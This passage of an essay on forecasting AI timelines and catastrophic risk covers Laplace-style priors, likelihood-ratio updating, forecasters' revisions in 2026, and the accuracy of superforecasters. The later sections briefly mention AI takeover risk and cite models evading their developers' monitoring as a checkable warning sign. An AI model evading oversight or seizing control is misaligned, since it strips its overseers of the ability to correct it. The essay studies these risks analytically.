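| 1 in 300 | 3% | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1% |

The starting date matters a great deal under Laplace's rule but hardly at all if the first-year chance is low. The years of failure also matter less in that case. If the first-year chance was 1 in 300, 67 years without success reduce the yearly chance only to 1 in 367. Decades without AGI are therefore weak evidence against AGI soon. In this framework, someone who gives AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 must have expected, before research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

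Davidson's final estimate for 2036 was 8%, with a range of 1% to 18% under other reasonable assumptions. This is higher than most estimates in the table, partly because it covered 16 years and partly because attempts can be counted in units other than years. The number of researchers and the computing power they use have grown so fast that a decade can contain a large share of all the effort ever made. With a 1956 start, Davidson's central estimate was 4% when counting years, 8% when counting researchers' work, and 15% when counting computing power.

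### Picking the comparison to suit the answer

Davidson chose the first-year chance by comparing AGI with other cases, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum summary, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, pointed out that the same prior should then apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, and medicine that extends life faster than people age. A defender could accept this and give each of them a few percent per decade. If that seems too high for mind reading, the comparison class is too broad, but there is no rule for narrowing it.

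A determined forecaster can get almost any answer by choosing what to compare dangerous AI with. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years without being wiped out, so a forecaster who treats dangerous AI as a possible extinction event can use Laplace's rule to give it a 0.003% chance in the next ten years. But a forecaster who groups it with the abilities that critics said AI would not have for decades can point to many that arrived sooner.

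A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a LessWrong explanation of the framework, made the deeper objection that AGI research had no clear first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson had already answered a similar objection by saying that the trials are a convenience, and that a forecaster can get similar results by directly stating how much total effort AGI is likely to take. That is true, but somebody still has to choose those probabilities. Davidson set several of the inputs by intuition and encouraged readers to try their own.

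The framework is more useful for exposing the assumptions behind a forecast than for producing one. In October 2025, the sceptic gave AGI well under a 0.1% chance of arriving within seven years. Under the framework, that forecast requires a first-year chance below about 1 in 7,000, unless later evidence had counted heavily against AGI. Davidson found it hard to justify a first-year chance below 1 in 3,000.

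None of these figures is a prior for dangerous AI. Dangerous abilities could come before AGI, which would make the right prior higher, or AGI could arrive without causing great harm, which would make it lower.

### How far evidence should move the starting point

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one claim over its opposite. If some result is five times as likely when dangerous AI is coming within ten years as when it is not, the ratio is 5. Updating means multiplying the odds by that ratio:

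new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 13% chance is the same as odds of 13 to 87. Multiplying by a likelihood ratio of 5 gives 65 to 87, or 43%. The same evidence would raise a 1% chance to 5%, an 8% chance to 30%, and a 45% chance to 80%. People who agree about the evidence can therefore still disagree about the forecast if they start from different probabilities.

The figure of 5 is only an illustration, and the real ratio is a matter of judgement. GPT-5.5 led GPT-4 by about two and a half times as much as Rudi C predicted. Such a lead is likely if dangerous AI is close, but it is also fairly likely if models improve quickly at mathematics and programming and then struggle in other areas. The more plausible someone finds the second possibility, the closer the ratio is to 1.

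The arguments that failed to persuade Rudi C may also have had a likelihood ratio close to 1, because people who feared AI would probably have written much the same things whether the danger was ten years away or a hundred. Test results are better evidence because they could easily have come out differently.

Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Two independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, would raise a probability of 13% to 79%. But if the second finding follows from the first, as a high score on one mathematics test tends to follow from a high score on another, the probability should stay close to the 43% that the first finding alone would give.

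Forecasters benefit from stating in advance what evidence would change their forecasts. Sarma and colleagues suggested that planners should revise their longer forecasts once AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or once it had substantially automated more than half of AI research. AI has arguably met the software condition for projects that are easy to check. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes two large projects on which AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work, though they received occasional reminders and wrote low-quality code. AI had not met the research condition by August, when Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development.

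If businesses run by AI started to make a profit against human competitors, Rob Wiblin, who presents a podcast for 80,000 Hours, would take it as a sign that AI was close to doing entire jobs. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes a café in Stockholm managed by an AI system. The system hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it also ordered 120 eggs, which the café could not cook. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.

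### What forecasters expected in late 2026

In November 2026, several well-known forecasters brought their dates forward within about two weeks. The biggest single reason for Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project was METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) covers the wider change of mind, in which the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

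The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had been more cautious. In June 2025 he argued that it was hard to get normal human-like work out of language models, in large part because they could not keep learning (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). But *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he is among those who changed their minds and that he now expects superintelligence by 2030. He gave the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason.

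Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, had changed his mind earlier. Wiblin quotes Christiano's March 2026 statement that transformative AI in one to four years was consistent with existing trends, and that there were no longer strong quantitative signs against its arriving soon. In November, Forbes Australia quoted him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

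Others expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, Ege Erdil gave a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert. Jack Clark of Anthropic expects faster progress, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026).

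| Date | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Ryan Greenblatt | AI research fully automated | about 26% by the end of 2028 |
| May 2026 | Jack Clark | AI able to do research and development with no human help | over 60% by the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
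| November 2026 | Mowshowitz | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Sentinel | superhuman AI | about 2028 |
| November 2026 | Dwarkesh Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| November 2026 | Ege Erdil | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | about 20% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Ege Erdil | full automation | median of 2040 |

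In 2023 Erdil expected AI to need 40 years (until about 2063) before it could do 99% of fully remote jobs. His median for full automation, which is if anything harder, is now more than 20 years earlier than that. Even the most sceptical forecaster in the table gives a one in five chance that AI will surpass every human expert within little more than two years.

The nine entries in the table are not independent evidence, however, because many of these people read the same METR assessment, saw the same mathematical proofs and follow one another's work. If METR was wrong about Anthropic, several of the forecasts would also be wrong. People who publish AI forecasts also tend to think already that AI matters a great deal.

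The forecasts also depend on what people decide to do. Lifland and colleagues assume that no government or company deliberately slows development by much. Mowshowitz thinks humanity could lose control of its future in 2027 but probably will not. He complains that many forecasters were only correcting for not having believed what the companies had said about their own progress.

### How Kokotajlo and Greenblatt changed their minds

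In July 2023, Kokotajlo told Rudi C that existential risk from AI was about four years away, which meant mid-2027. That date has not arrived, so nobody can score the forecast yet. Kokotajlo has since forecast narrower events that are easier to check, and the dates have moved both earlier and later.

When Kokotajlo's group began writing *AI 2027*, the scenario matched Kokotajlo's median dates. By the time they published it in April 2025, those dates had moved somewhat later, according to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecast full automation of programming three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed the date of humanity's possible destruction. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* said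 that this and other articles contained substantial errors.

The dates then moved earlier again. The table gives each author's median date for the automated coder, the group's milestone for programming. The first two rows come from Kokotajlo and colleagues, and the last comes from Lifland and colleagues.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
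| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The forecasts behind these medians are very uncertain. In August Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the automated coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and their colleague Brendan Halstead's ran from January 2027 to January 2050. All three use the same model, but they choose their own inputs and then adjust the results by judgement. Halstead cut the model's probability for January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80% because it felt too confident.

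Kokotajlo grew more confident because three extrapolations gave nearly the same date. One used the length of tasks that models can complete, another the speed-up AI gives programmers, and another the revenue of AI companies. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but it depends on parameters the authors had to guess. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed what they already thought.

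Greenblatt's estimates have varied more. At the start of 2025 he gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the start of 2029. After GPT-5, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he reduced this to about 15%, because progress that year had been fast but without the very large jumps he had thought possible. His estimate for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%. By April 2026 his estimate for the start of 2029 had risen to 26%.

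Greenblatt had expected the 50% time horizon to double every 170 days and reach two weeks around the start of 2028. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was already about a week in November 2026, and at the recent pace it would reach two weeks in the spring of 2027. Greenblatt also identified a more specific error. He had thought models could handle software tasks about four times as long as METR's if the work was easy to check and needed few new ideas. Redwood Research now puts the factor at about 20, because an agent can write its own tests and keep correcting its mistakes until the program passes them.

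Greenblatt's forecast went down and then up, and Kokotajlo's dates moved later before they moved earlier. These reversals are not a sign of bad forecasting. A forecaster who can tell which way the next revision will go should make it at once, so a good forecast should be about as likely to move later as earlier. Forecasts that always move in the same direction are more suspicious, because they suggest the forecaster responds too slowly.

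### Surveys of researchers and superforecasters

Surveys of AI researchers have shifted toward earlier dates for advanced AI. Sarma and colleagues report on a large 2023 survey in which the median researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years sooner than in a survey a year earlier. The median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

The gap between 2047 and 2116 is hard to explain. Employers would need time to replace people with machines that did everything better, but 69 years is a long time for that. Different wordings of the same question also moved the answer by 10 to 15 years. The researchers know a lot about their own work, but many of them may never have thought carefully about these questions.

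Sceptics have often relied on such surveys. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* cited the 2116 date, along with a survey of superforecasters whose median date for AGI was 2081. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* likewise said that most experts and superforecasters expected AGI to take about 50 or 100 years. That was a reasonable argument in April 2025, since superforecasters have earned their reputation on other subjects, but it depends on how well the same groups forecast AI.

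In a 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts predicted events connected with threats to humanity, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
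| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters were not pessimistic about every technology. Both groups greatly overestimated how much the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would fall and how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

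The results also partly support Rudi C's reasoning. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Assuming that nothing dramatic will happen is usually right. But the forecasters also failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, and in AI the trend was upward. When a quantity has been rising quickly for years, the cautious forecast is that it will keep rising.

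### Who was too slow, and by how much

In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted in six months generally took six to 18 months.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
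|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
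| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium problem | median of over 1,000 researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | most forecasters: no large effect yet | no large effect yet |

The mathematics forecast was the worst, about 28 years too late. Todd did little better, giving only a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and unsolved problems.

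The forecasts that held up were about the wider economy, where most people expected little effect on growth or jobs so soon. Adoption at work was somewhat faster than forecasters expected, but test scores exceeded forecasts by much more. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption would predict this pattern, at least over such a short period.

Some forecasts were too fast. Todd's median forecast for AI revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out too high. Events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted. But its revenue forecast was too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. It also predicted that China would centralize its AI projects by mid-2026, which Lifland and colleagues count as a miss.

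Kokotajlo's longer record is good. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says a reader could mistake his 2021 forecast for a slightly garbled history of the following four years. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also collaborated with him on *AI 2027*. Choosing the best forecaster after the event also selects partly for luck.

The heads of AI companies have a less consistent record than Todd's scores imply. The commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* noted that Dario Amodei had predicted something like AGI in two to three years, and was still predicting it in two to three years 20 months later. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's official March 2025 forecast of AI that matches Nobel prizewinners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. That date has nearly arrived, and AI has arguably reached this standard in mathematics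 but shows much less sign of it in most other fields.

Todd's scores may also exaggerate how many separate mistakes people made. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, and then the new trend continued. One wrong guess about the trend could have produced most of the errors in mathematics, programming and task length. Six or seven forecasts that were too slow therefore don't show that the next one will be too slow as well, especially now that many forecasters have adjusted.

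### Whether errors about benchmarks carry over to danger

A forecaster who is wrong about test scores may still be right about catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe can be split into two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(capability) × P(catastrophe, given the capability)

Todd's scores are evidence almost entirely about whether dangerous capabilities will arrive, rather than whether they would lead to a catastrophe. Suppose a sceptic had given these capabilities a 20% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 2% chance of leading to a catastrophe if they did, for an overall risk of 0.4%. If the sceptic raises the 20% to 80% because of the scores, the overall risk rises fourfold but is still only 1.6%. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would follow 30% of the time would go from 6% to 24% on the same evidence. Both should multiply their forecasts by four, and the forecasts would still differ by a factor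 of 15.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared how accurate participants in the 2022 tournament had been on questions with known answers with how much risk they saw to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. On this evidence, the people who worried most about extinction were about as accurate at short-term forecasting as those who worried least.

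People can easily over-read this result, because failing to find a connection does not show that there is none. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so the researchers had little difference in skill to connect with anything. The 38 questions also covered energy and weapons, and someone can forecast those well and AI poorly.

Forecasts of catastrophe are also very hard to score. If humanity survives until 2036, both a person who gave a 1% risk and a person who gave a 30% risk will have seen the outcome they thought most likely. Forecasters need smaller events that can be checked sooner and that the two sides expect at different rates, such as successful AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, or models that evade their developers' monitoring. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will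 have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

How much the forecasting record weakens a sceptic's case therefore depends on the sceptic's reasons. It does little to weaken the case of someone who accepts rapid progress but relies on safeguards, slow adoption or the rarity of competent terrorists, and the forecasts about jobs and growth even provide some support for that view. Rudi C argued that models would stay weak, slow, expensive and dependent on people. Those are predictions about capability, on which forecasters who expected slow progress have most often been wrong.
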